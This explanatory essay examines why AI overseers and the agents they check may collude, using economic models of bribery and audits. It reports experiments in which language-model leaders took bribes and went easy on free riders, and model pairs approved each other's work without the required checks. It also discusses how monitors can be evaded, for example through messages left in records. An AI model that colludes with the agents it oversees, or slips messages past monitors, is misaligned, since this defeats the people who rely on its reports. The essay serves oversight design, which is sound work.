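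*SWARM+* (2026) tested AI agents that assign computing jobs among themselves. In a flat network, the time to assign a job grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. A hierarchy kept that time at about one second as agents and jobs increased together. But in a larger hierarchy with three levels, delay built up from one level to the next.

### Overhead in teams of AI agents

The most detailed measurements of coordination overhead in AI agent teams come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team design, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and checks their results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other. Hybrid teams do both, and independent agents work separately until a program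 joins their answers.

| Design | Turns per task | Overhead | Error amplification | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

On average, a centralised team needed almost four times as many turns (rounds of reasoning and response) as a single agent and solved about the same share of tasks. Results varied widely by task. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at once, but 50% worse at a planning game in which each step depended on the last.

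The error figures, including the 4.4 for centralised teams, estimate from the agents' transcripts how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not ratios of failed tasks. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Error amplification did not predict performance by itself once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) focus on a different predictor, how well a single agent does alone. Once the single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, extra agents were unlikely to help. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of the test cases, which were programming and command-line tasks. They call it a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. The strongest models in the experiments, such as GPT-5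 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available, so many of today's agents are presumably above the threshold on the same tasks.

None of this measures how much compliance checks slow decisions. The orchestrator also directs the work, so it is a manager rather than an overseer. Turns are also not the same as time, because agents can take them simultaneously. Kim and colleagues found that turns grew faster than the number of agents, and their formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. With pairing, turns should grow more slowly, because each overseer talks mainly to one agent and each new pair adds only one such link.

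### Letting the agent carry on during the check

The obvious remedy is to let the agent keep working while the overseer checks. The worker in the ten-second example could then get back to 360 payments an hour, because it would no longer wait the 2 seconds the overseer needs to check each one.

By default, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents starts the agent and the check on the user's request at the same time, so the agent may already have used its tools by the time the request fails the check. Developers can make the agent wait for the check instead, which OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends when starting the agent is too costly or risky. It also recommends pausing for approval before actions such as cancelling an order.

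So the remedy removes the delay only for reversible actions. A worker can correct a draft payment, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. Information is even harder to take back, because deleting a leaked customer list doesn't delete the recipient's copy.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million actions by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. If only those actions had to wait for a two-second check, the average delay would fall to 0.016 seconds per action.

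That is probably too optimistic for the payments office. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. Claude also judged each action in isolation, so it could not tell whether several reversible actions together had a permanent effect. If one action in ten sends money, the average delay is 0.2 seconds, still a tenth of the delay if every action waited.

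Before a payment goes out, the worker also has to wait for the overseer to finish checking the steps that led to it. Suppose the worker copies the wrong account number from an invoice into the supplier's record and then orders a payment. The order matches the record, so checking the order against the record would miss the error. If the overseer has fallen behind on the earlier steps, the worker now faces some of the delay it had avoided.

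A company can sometimes make an action reversible for a while. The payments office could hold all orders until five o'clock, giving overseers the afternoon to cancel bad ones. Suppliers would get their money a few hours later, but no worker would have to stop. This wouldn't work for a trader whose price may be gone in a second.

People who use coding agents seem to move towards this kind of oversight as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, which is plausible, but we can't tell from the figures whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

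Some actions will always have to wait for approval, so the company must decide what happens if no verdict arrives. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises refusing the action if the reviewer times out or is unavailable. Under that rule, if each agent has its own overseer, a single crash would stop an agent from taking any action that needs approval, whereas a shared pool of ten overseers could keep reviewing with the remaining nine.

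## Why an overseer and its agent may collude

Waiting for an overseer's verdict is worthwhile only if the overseer reports what she finds. Suppose she discovers that a worker in the payments office has sent a supplier $12,000 without the company's consent. She can tell the company, or she can keep quiet in return for something from the worker. This hidden exchange, called a *side contract*, benefits the overseer and the worker but harms the company.

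### A supervisor who can hide but not invent

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), by the economist Jean Tirole, is the standard analysis of side contracts. It models a hierarchy of a principal, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who watches the agent for signs that the work was easy, not for broken rules.

For example, a worker might have to clear 1,000 invoices a month, which takes 160 hours in a hard month and 120 in an easy one. He knows which kind of month it is, but the supervisor only sometimes finds proof of it. The worker knows whether the supervisor has found proof. The company sees only the number of cleared invoices and the supervisor's report. In an easy month, the worker would like the company to believe the month was hard, because he could then clear the usual 1,000 invoices and take 40 hours off.

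Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide proof but can't forge it. The worker will therefore pay her only to hide proof of an easy month. He wants the company to see proof of a hard month, and if she finds nothing, she has nothing to hide.

The model also assumes that the supervisor and the worker keep any bargain they make. Even so, Tirole showed that some contract without bribery always serves the company at least as well as one with it, because the company can pay the supervisor as much for her evidence as the worker would pay her to hide it. But the supervisor dislikes risk, and her pay now depends on what she happens to find, so the company has to pay her more on average. The threat of collusion therefore costs the company money even if nobody ever takes a bribe.

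### The price of an honest report

The same reasoning applies to compliance if the overseer finds proof of a violation instead of proof of an easy month. Let *G* be the worker's gain from her silence, *s* the share of any payment that reaches her, and *R* her reward for reporting. The worker will pay at most *G*, of which she receives *sG*. No bribe can beat the reward if

*R* ≥ *sG*.

In other words, the reward must be at least the worker's gain from silence, less what is lost in transferring it.

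Suppose the overseer's silence is worth 100 to the worker, who has to bribe her with gifts because cash is easy to trace. If she values the gifts at 60% of what they cost him, her reward for reporting him must be at least 60 to prevent the bribe. If the reward were only 50, he could spend 90 on gifts worth 54 to her, and both would be better off than if she reported him. If nothing were lost in the transfer, the reward would have to be 100, which matches the condition in Strulovici's monitoring chain when there is no risk of a false accusation.

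Tirole added the transfer loss in a 1992 model. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) explains the loss by the supervisor's risk aversion, which the 1986 model had assumed. It also finds that the loss depends on the size of the stakes, so a fixed 60% is a simplification.

An outside audit changes both sides of the bargain. If an auditor finds a fraction *q* of hidden violations, the worker's gain from silence falls to (1 − *q*)*G*, because he may be punished anyway. The overseer also risks losing something worth *F*, such as her job. The condition becomes

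*R* ≥ *s*(1 − *q*)*G* − *qF*.

| Situation | Smallest reward that keeps the overseer honest |
|---|---|
| Silence is worth 100, and 60% of a payment arrives | 60 |
| Silence is worth only 50 | 30 |
| Only 30% of a payment arrives | 30 |
| An auditor finds one hidden violation in ten, and the overseer then loses 200 | 34 |
| Silence is worth 200 | 120 |

A company can reduce the stakes of collusion by limiting how much each worker may pay out. It can also make it harder for a worker to repay an overseer's favour by closing off the usual ways of doing so. Beim's proposed three-year ban on bank regulators joining banks would close off one of them, since a future job is a form of payment.

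The last row shows the risk of harsh penalties. As *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) pointed out, doubling the worker's penalty also doubles what he will pay to avoid it. A harsher penalty for the overseer has the opposite effect. In the audit example, raising her loss from 200 to 400 cuts the necessary reward from 34 to 14, but many overseers have little to lose beyond their jobs.

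All of this depends on Tirole's assumption that the overseer can't invent evidence. If she can, she may fabricate reports for the reward, as in Strulovici's chain, or demand money from honest workers by threatening to accuse them.

### Why pairing makes promises easier to keep

If a worker offers an overseer a bribe, neither can sue when the overseer takes the money and reports the worker anyway, or when the worker never pays. They need some other reason to trust each other, and pairing provides one because they expect to keep dealing with each other.

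Suppose the company pays only 40 for a report, and the worker promises the overseer 70 for each violation she hides, of which she receives 42. He could refuse to pay once she has kept quiet, but she would then stop covering for him, which would cost him 30 (100 − 70) on each later violation. He does better to pay if he expects to need her silence at least three more times.

Suppose an agent expects to commit about 20 more violations, and neither he nor the overseer who catches him knows when their work together will end. If she is his own overseer, all 20 will come to her, so he pays her for staying silent this time because he will need her silence again. If she is one of a pool of ten, only about two of the 20 will come to her, so he would rather keep the money. She can predict this, so she reports him. The pool stops deterring collusion in this way if its members tell each other which agents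 pay their debts.

Familiarity also makes favours less wasteful. The worker learns what his overseer values, and can recommend her or help with her backlog instead of buying her gifts. If she receives 90% of the value of a favour worth 100, rather than 60%, the company has to pay her 90 instead of 60 for an honest report.

A long relationship also makes collusion harder to detect. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, point out that two people who deal with each other repeatedly may bargain before anyone breaks a rule. The worker then commits the violation only if the overseer has agreed to hide it, so the company receives no report whether or not they reach a deal. A pair with no reported violations may therefore be honest or corrupt.

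The worker may threaten the overseer instead of bribing it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study an agent who can retaliate against the monitor who reports him. Their remedy is for the principal to limit how much its response reveals about what the monitor said, for example by sometimes investigating without a report. This matters particularly under pairing, because a worker with only one overseer has little doubt about who reported him.

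The main argument for keeping an overseer with one worker is that she knows more. Suppose a dedicated overseer notices 90% of violations and sells her silence on a fifth of those, while a rotating one notices 70% and sells her silence on 5% of those. The dedicated overseer still reports more violations, 72% against 66.5%. The company would do better with rotation only if the dedicated overseer sold her silence on more than about 26% of the violations she noticed.

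That comparison makes pairing look somewhat better than it is. A worker can save his worst violations for when he has bribed his overseer to stay silent, but he can't plan around an honest overseer's misses because he doesn't know which violations she will overlook.

### Outside auditors, and when to tolerate bribes

Kofman and Lawarree (1993) modeled internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager they examine, and external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. They found that the best contract may involve sending in the external auditor at random. A hierarchy that pairs agents with overseers can use the same remedy, with the dedicated overseer in the internal auditor's role.

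Whether auditing saves money depends on how common violations are. Suppose one action in 100 is a violation, perhaps an accidental one, and nothing the company does changes that rate. A reward of 60 for reporting each violation then costs the company 0.60 per action. Auditing one action in ten lowers the necessary reward to 34, or 0.34 per action. The saving of 0.26 per action covers the audits only if each one costs less than 2.60. Audits make more sense if overseers might fabricate reports to earn a large reward. Auditing about 23% of actions would remove the need for a reward.

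The overseer also has to believe that the audits will happen. If everyone behaves, audits find nothing, and the company is tempted to skip them to save money. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) analysed a principal who can't commit in advance to auditing. They found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be completely useless, even when the sanctions for fraud are very severe. In their model, the drawback of colluding is the risk of being detected later, and their results support hiring independent outside auditors.

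Letting a few overseers take bribes is sometimes cheaper than stopping them. In Kofman and Lawarree (1996), *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, the principal doesn't know which auditors are honest. The principal must therefore reward all of them to stop the dishonest ones from taking bribes, even though the honest ones would have refused anyway.

If one overseer in 20 is dishonest, the company pays 20 rewards of 60 for every violation that would otherwise have stayed hidden. It should tolerate the bribery if a hidden violation costs it less than the total of 1,200. If half the overseers are dishonest, the threshold falls to 120.

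This calculation leaves out the effect on workers' behaviour. In a pool, a worker has a one-in-20 chance of drawing a dishonest overseer each time, so he still has reason to follow the rules. Under pairing, a worker with a dishonest overseer will probably find out, and can then break the rules every day. Tolerating bribes is therefore riskier under pairing.

Vafaï (2015), in *La collusion dans les firmes*, reached the opposite conclusion, that a firm should deter both kinds of collusion if its supervisor can collude either with the agent or with the principal against the agent. In the second kind, a company might, for instance, ask a supervisor to hide evidence that a worker had earned a bonus.

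### Planted violations and planted bribes

A worker can also pay his overseer in advance to stop looking. She then has no evidence to hide, so an investigator who searches her files will find nothing suspicious. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if checking is likely to produce information at a low cost.

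If checking takes effort, the company needs a way to tell whether the overseer is doing it. Rahman's answer was the secret test, as in Ann's restaurant. The general version uses two payments. Suppose the overseer values the effort of a check at 1, and the company secretly asks the worker to commit a violation in 2% of cases. The company pays the overseer 50 for reporting a violation it requested, and about 1.02 for reporting "no violation" when it requested none.

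If the overseer always reports "no violation" without looking, she earns 1 on average. If she checks, she earns 2 but spends 1 on effort, so the two choices are equally good and a slightly higher payment makes checking better. The payment for spotting a planted violation has to rise as the chance of one falls.

Rahman concedes that the worker can weaken the scheme by warning the overseer. Suppose the worker commits a violation that the company didn't ask for and tells her so. She now earns 1.02 if she reports "no violation" and nothing if she tells the truth, so she has a reason to lie even without a bribe. Rahman shows that different payments can remove the worker's reason to volunteer this information, but they can't stop the overseer from buying it. He adds that a contract can prevent collusion if there is a second worker.

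The company could also plant violations without the worker's knowledge, but this would detect an inattentive overseer much better than a corrupt one. The worker couldn't warn her about tests, but he could still tell her which violations are his. She could then pass every test by reporting everything except the violations he has asked her to hide.

To test for corruption, the company has to plant a bribe. Rahman's examples from policing are closer to this. Internal investigators in some American police departments dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. They also set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer protection for money.

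The company can test the worker instead. Ortner and Chassang describe Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Such a test is easier if workers regularly meet new overseers, because a worker who has had the same overseer for years will be careful around a replacement.

### Bribes that are hard to price

To bribe an overseer, a worker has to know roughly what she will accept. Ortner and Chassang propose making that hard to guess. The company detects a false report with some probability and then dismisses the overseer, so the bribe she will accept depends on what she would lose by being dismissed. The company secretly varies that loss from one overseer to the next.

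For example, suppose a violation earns the worker 100, a report costs him 200, and the company detects 20% of false reports. Suppose also that the overseer receives the full value of any bribe. An overseer paid 500 loses 100 on average by lying, so the bribe has to exceed 100, which would use up the worker's profit. Paying every overseer 500 therefore deters the worker from committing the violation.

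Now suppose the company pays half of its overseers 500 and the other half nothing beyond what keeps them in the job. The worker doesn't know which kind of overseer he has. If he offers a token bribe, he faces a 50% chance of a penalty of 200, and that expected loss of 100 cancels his profit of 100. If he offers enough to satisfy any overseer, he again makes no profit. The violation still doesn't pay, and the average cost has fallen from 500 to 250. With the best possible spread of pay between 0 and 500, it falls to about 153.

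Overseers may reasonably resent a pay lottery. The company could instead pay them all the same and secretly recheck some overseers' work more often than others'. Ortner and Chassang prefer this in practice, because extra scrutiny places little burden on an honest overseer.

Random incentives can also backfire. Workers may already be unsure what a bribe will cost, because some overseers have stronger scruples than others. Random incentives reduce crime if weak scruples are more common than strong ones over the relevant range, but fixed incentives work better if strong scruples are more common.

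A company that doesn't know how scrupulous its overseers are can still learn from their reports. The total number is misleading, because it may rise when overseers become more honest or when workers break more rules. Ortner and Chassang instead compare how often overseers on different pay report violations under the same scheme. Suppose those with low, medium and high pay report violations in 2%, 3% and 6% of cases, and medium pay is halfway between the other two. The rates for low and high pay average 4%, which is above the 3% for medium pay, so moving a few overseers from medium pay to low and high pay should reduce violations.

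Pairing weakens the method because a worker with a lasting overseer has to find out only once what bribe she will accept. If he offers her a token bribe, he might lose 100 if she reports him, but if she accepts, he can earn nearly 100 on every later violation. The company would have to change the overseers' incentives often enough that he couldn't reuse what he had learnt.

### Overseers without pay or careers

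An AI overseer normally earns no wage that it could lose and can't use a gift. Training can provide a similar incentive if developers reward the overseer for catching violations and penalise it for missing them. But those rewards only shape how the overseer behaves later, so once training ends, the company can't outbid a bribe by offering it more money.

The greater concern is that an overseer may collude without a bribe. If training has given the agent and its overseer the same unwanted goal, a violation that serves the goal has some value *B* to the overseer. The necessary reward then rises from *sG* to *sG* + *B*, and making transfers harder does not reduce *B*. Shared habits could have a similar effect without a shared goal, for example if both models treat the same risky shortcut as normal.

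Tirole's assumption that a supervisor can't invent evidence is easier to satisfy with AI. A monitor model can make a false accusation, but the company's software can check any passage the monitor quotes against the agent's record, as long as the agent can't alter that record.

An operator can also give each agent its own monitor without repeated dealings between the two, by erasing the monitor's memory after every check and supplying a history of the agent's work from the logs. The monitor would still have most of the knowledge that makes a lasting overseer useful, but it couldn't remember promises or favors owed. The agent might still leave messages for the monitor in the records, so the operator would have to control what goes into that history.

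Rotating overseers may do less to prevent collusion among AI agents than it does among people. A fresh copy of the same model has the same training as the copy it replaces, and would probably accept the same bargain or overlook the same violation. A useful rotation requires a different model, preferably one with different training.

With AI, a company can easily test a monitor by having software add a forbidden payment to the record without telling the agent. The test is informative only if the monitor can't distinguish the planted payment from a real one. The company can just as easily secretly vary how often it rechecks the monitor's verdicts, but this deters collusion only if the monitor's behaviour depends on the chance of being caught.

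### Leniency without a bargain

An overseer may let a violation pass without colluding, because she likes the worker, dislikes arguments or thinks the rule is silly. The deferential examiners in Beim's study of the New York Fed may have been lenient for such reasons.

An overseer and a worker collude when each gets something from the other, even if they never discuss it. If a worker never complains about his overseer's long lunches and she never looks closely at his payments, they are colluding by habit, and either might stop if the other did. An overseer who goes easy on a worker whether or not he does anything for her is being lenient, but she isn't colluding.

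The right remedy depends on why the overseer is lenient. Blocking gifts and future jobs has no effect on an overseer who wants neither. A reward for reports may persuade her to report a violation she would rather forgive, but it won't help her recognise one she considers normal. Rotation helps if she is lenient because she knows the worker well, but does little if she is lenient with everyone.

Planted violations can help distinguish a lenient overseer from a colluding one. A lenient overseer will tend to let them pass, as she does real ones, while a colluding overseer will report them because the worker hasn't asked her to hide them. If an overseer reports the planted violations but an outside auditor keeps finding real ones that she missed, the company has reason to suspect a side contract, though the real violations may be harder to spot.

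When the monitor is a model, the company can also submit the same record under another agent's name. If the monitor flags the payment only under the other name, it is favouring its own agent, whether through a bargain or familiarity. If it clears the payment under both names, the leniency doesn't depend on the name, though the monitor might still recognise its agent's writing style. Experiments with human inspectors and language models have begun to measure this kind of leniency.

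## Evidence of leniency among inspectors and language models

Leniency is hard to measure because outsiders usually see only the overseer's report. A factory that passes inspection may be safe, or its inspector may have been lenient. Researchers need other evidence to tell which, such as a second inspector's measurements or a record of later problems.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could cause serious pollution must have an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm.

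In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly put about half of 473 plants under new auditing rules for two years. For those plants, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

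Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked some plants that were still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of the plants were over the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Some auditors probably took no measurements, because plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the cost of taking the samples.

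Under the old rules, about 29% of all readings falsely showed a pollutant within its limit. The new rules cut that to about 5%. Some false reporting continued, since the auditors' particle readings still clustered just below the limit more often than the colleges' did.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, accounted for most of the reduction, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

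Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations under the new ones. So the false reports can't all have come from a few bad firms, and replacing one firm with another on the old terms would probably have changed little. The reports had been unreliable even though Gujarat already rotated auditors, barring a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off firms that filed false reports.

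Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show which mattered most. There is weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep getting business despite the rechecks. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe its auditor even though the official fee came from the central fund.

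The rechecks also tested auditors, as Rahman's planted violations did, but without anyone having to stage a violation. Pollution varies from day to day, so an auditor who hasn't measured it can't reliably guess what the college will find.

### Inspectors who return to the same site

An inspector may also become lenient because she knows the people she inspects. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) looked for this in 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors all worked for one large firm, which checked whether suppliers followed their customers' rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. The researchers compared each factory with itself over time and allowed for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next.

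Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. When the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, the team reported 8% fewer than when the customer paid. Both effects are small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat, but the studies measure different things. Short and colleagues had no independent measurements, so they couldn't tell how many violations went unreported by every team.

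The 4% reduction is a net effect. A returning auditor should know where the factory keeps its records and which exits it tends to lock, which should help her find more violations, yet returning auditors reported fewer. This is evidence against the main argument for pairing, but it isn't decisive, because an auditor who comes back from time to time knows a factory much less well than a dedicated overseer knows her worker.

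Returning auditors may also be inattentive rather than lenient. Short and colleagues suggest they concentrate on problems they found last time and overlook new ones. If so, training might help as much as rotation. In their study, a team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses reported about one more violation per audit.

Another drawback of counting violations is that a lower count may mean the factory has improved. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) used product recalls instead. They examined how well seven years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants predicted later recalls. Ball explained in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that he chose recalls "because that's hard to manipulate".

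The result of an investigator's first inspection of a plant predicted future recalls well, but results from the same investigator's repeat visits were much less predictive. According to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, the risk of a recall was also 21% higher when the same investigator came a second time and 57% higher after a third visit. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball said that the risk rose whatever result the investigator gave.

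The second figure is less certain than the first. A third of the 4,767 inspections that Ball, Siemsen and Shah counted were repeat visits, but only 285 were an investigator's third or later visit to a plant.

Leniency by the investigator would explain why her reports stopped predicting recalls, but it wouldn't by itself make the devices worse. Siemsen suggested that plants relax their standards once managers know the investigator. If he is right, familiarity changes the agent's behaviour as well as the overseer's. However, the FDA doesn't assign investigators at random. If it tends to send the same person back to plants with a bad record, those plants would have more recalls anyway.

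### Leaders who could take bribes

Neither of those studies could observe the exchanges between an inspector and a manager, but with language models, researchers can record every offer and reply. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which one AI agent enforced a rule on four others and could accept payments from them.

Each game had 15 rounds. In every round, each of the five players received 10 points and decided how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, depending on the game, and divided it equally. With a multiplier of 2.5, a player who puts in 10 points gets only 5 back, while the group gets 25. Each player therefore earns most by putting in nothing (free riding), but the group earns most when everybody puts in everything.

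One player was the leader throughout. The leader saw what each member had contributed and could fine any of them. The fined points disappeared, so the leader didn't profit from them. In some games, members could also offer the leader points as a bribe, with a short note attached. The leader could accept the bribe and still fine the member.

When GPT-5.6 Luna played all the roles, it usually did. The table gives the average fines for members who contributed nothing.

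| Leader's instructions | Fine if the free rider offered nothing | Fine if the free rider offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own earnings | 7.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Maximise its own and the group's earnings | 2.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |

Bribery reduced the fine enough that a member could still come out ahead by free riding. Free riding gains a member 7, 5 or 3 points, depending on the multiplier. The fine of 7.7 points without a bribe exceeds all three gains, but a member who gives a one-point bribe is fined only 1.8 points and so loses 2.8 in total, which is less than any of the gains.

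Leaders that had to consider the group imposed such light fines that free riding was profitable on average, even without a bribe. They had some reason to be lenient, because every fine reduced the earnings they were supposed to maximise. But telling an overseer to serve the principal didn't make it stricter or stop the favouritism.

A free rider that offered a payment and escaped a fine did the same again in the next round about 75% to 83% of the time. When the leader refused the payment, members put 1.2 to 2.9 points more into the pool in the next round. Allowing payments reduced the groups' earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%.

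In groups made up of Claude Haiku 5.5, members rarely offered bribes and leaders generally didn't reward the few who did, but the leaders were bad at choosing fines. Once payments were possible, leaders pursuing their own earnings raised fines by about 26%, while members contributed 16% less and the group earned 11.5% less. Leaders that put the group first did even worse, with members contributing about 2 of their 10 points, compared with about 5 under self-interested leaders.

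### How disclosure spread the bribery

In half of the games, every player could see what had happened in earlier rounds, including all contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's replies and fines. The notes stayed private. Baltaji and Varshney also ran games with a scripted player that never contributed and offered the leader one point every round. The table shows how disclosure changed the group's earnings.

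| Leader's instructions | Luna | Luna, with scripted briber | Haiku | Haiku, with scripted briber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | −7.3% | −15.2% | No clear change | −4.5% |
| Own and group's earnings | No clear change | −12.4% | No clear change | −6.1% |
| Group's earnings first | No clear change | No clear change | +9.1% | −8.6% |

Disclosure usually made things worse because members learned from it how to cheat. In the Luna groups, they could see that the scripted player paid a one-point bribe, contributed nothing and mostly escaped punishment. The leader kept its post for the whole game whatever it did, so members could do nothing about it, but they could copy the briber. Offers to the leader rose at least ninefold, although from a very low level. Under two of the three kinds of leader, members also cut their contributions by about half.

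Haiku members rarely copied the bribery. They seem to have reacted to the free riding itself. They gave less once they saw another player give nothing, even when the leader had fined that player. Disclosure helped only in the Haiku groups that had a leader that put the group first and no scripted briber. Members of those groups had little misconduct to imitate, and they contributed 44% more.

Because the experimenters revealed everything at once, we can't tell whether seeing the contributions or seeing the leader's decisions did more harm. Hiding the leader's decisions might have stopped the bribery from spreading in the Luna groups, but the Haiku members would still have seen the free riding that discouraged them.

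The rechecks in Gujarat also exposed overseers' conduct, but to people who used the information to set the auditors' pay. This suggests that the effect of exposing a lenient overseer depends on who finds out and what they can do about it. If an audit of the payments office finds that an overseer has been hiding violations, the company should hear first and act on it, because if the other workers hear about it while she keeps her job, they learn that overseers can be bought.

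### Agents that approve each other's work

Two overseers can also be lenient with each other without any payment. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied how long such an arrangement lasts, using an environment that Shi, Zhang and Yang developed earlier that year.

In each of a series of episodes, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, both test a small computer program and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange two messages each about their work, and each accepts or rejects the other's result. An agent may accept only after reading the other's complete log. But a message can hold just 200 characters and the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000, so the only way to follow the rule is to reject.

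The reward gives agents a reason to relax the rule. An agent earns 10 points when it judges its partner's work correctly and another 10 when its partner judges the agent's work correctly. Since most of the work is correct, both agents do better if they accept it based on a summary. Shi, Zhang and Yang found that agents did this in 94% of runs across ten models. Sometimes the agents openly agreed to relax the rule, and sometimes one of them began doing so without saying anything.

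Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. He saved each pair's history at its second such episode, then resumed it several times with one thing changed. He used 15 histories from each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes that were collusive.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
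| Reward stopped, and the agents were told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without an explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continued | 12% | 79% | 16% |

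Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion, which then continued after the reward stopped. One Gemini agent noted in its private reasoning that there were no more rewards and that it was "torn", then accepted the work anyway. But the result may depend on the task. In a small follow-up where GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases, telling them that the reward had stopped nearly ended the collusion, which occurred in 1 of 25 episodes.

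The penalty had less effect than one might expect, perhaps because it was too small. An agent lost 10 points for accepting work without the log, which only cancelled the 10 points it earned for correctly accepting good work. Rejecting good work also earned nothing, so the agent had little reason to change. A message that named the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna but a much smaller one on the other two models.

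Repairing the rule worked best. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now get through, then planted faults in Bob's work. Agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty results, about as few as agents with no memory of colluding did.

That makes these agents seem to be struggling with an impossible instruction more than conspiring. Other tests on GPT-6-Luna support this. An auditor asked colluding agents whether they had received the complete log, and threatened to fine their partner if they hadn't. In 60 answers, no agent lied to protect its partner. When Bob admitted that his work might be wrong and asked for a favour, Alice accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

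A company that finds its overseers ignoring a rule should first check whether they can follow it. If the overseers in the payments office must read the whole contract behind each invoice, but their software displays only the first page, they will learn to approve payments without reading the rest, and replacing them won't help.

### Rotation, memory, different models and separate pay

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) advocate several of these remedies in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, which lists the measures that people use against collusion and proposes a version of each for AI. They did not test the proposals, but the experiments are relevant to four of them.

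The first remedy is rotation, which bank regulators use with their examiners. Idowu and colleagues propose rotating the agents' partners and model versions, as well as the overseers. The studies of factories and medical device plants support rotating human inspectors, though Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation can fail when the inspected party still pays the inspector.

Cahyono's results are more discouraging. With no reward, replacing one agent ended the joint collusion because the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but its partner still accepted it in 56% to 99% of verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward, the newcomer soon learnt to accept it too. Within five episodes, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced colluder returned to collusion in 15 of 30 runs, while pairs of new agents colluded in 2 of 15. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. New DeepSeek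 pairs always colluded within five episodes, so an experienced partner could not raise the rate.

If the payments office rotates only its overseers, each new overseer will be paired with a worker who has already learnt that summaries are good enough. The company should first remove whatever rewards this habit, then deal with both the worker and the overseer.

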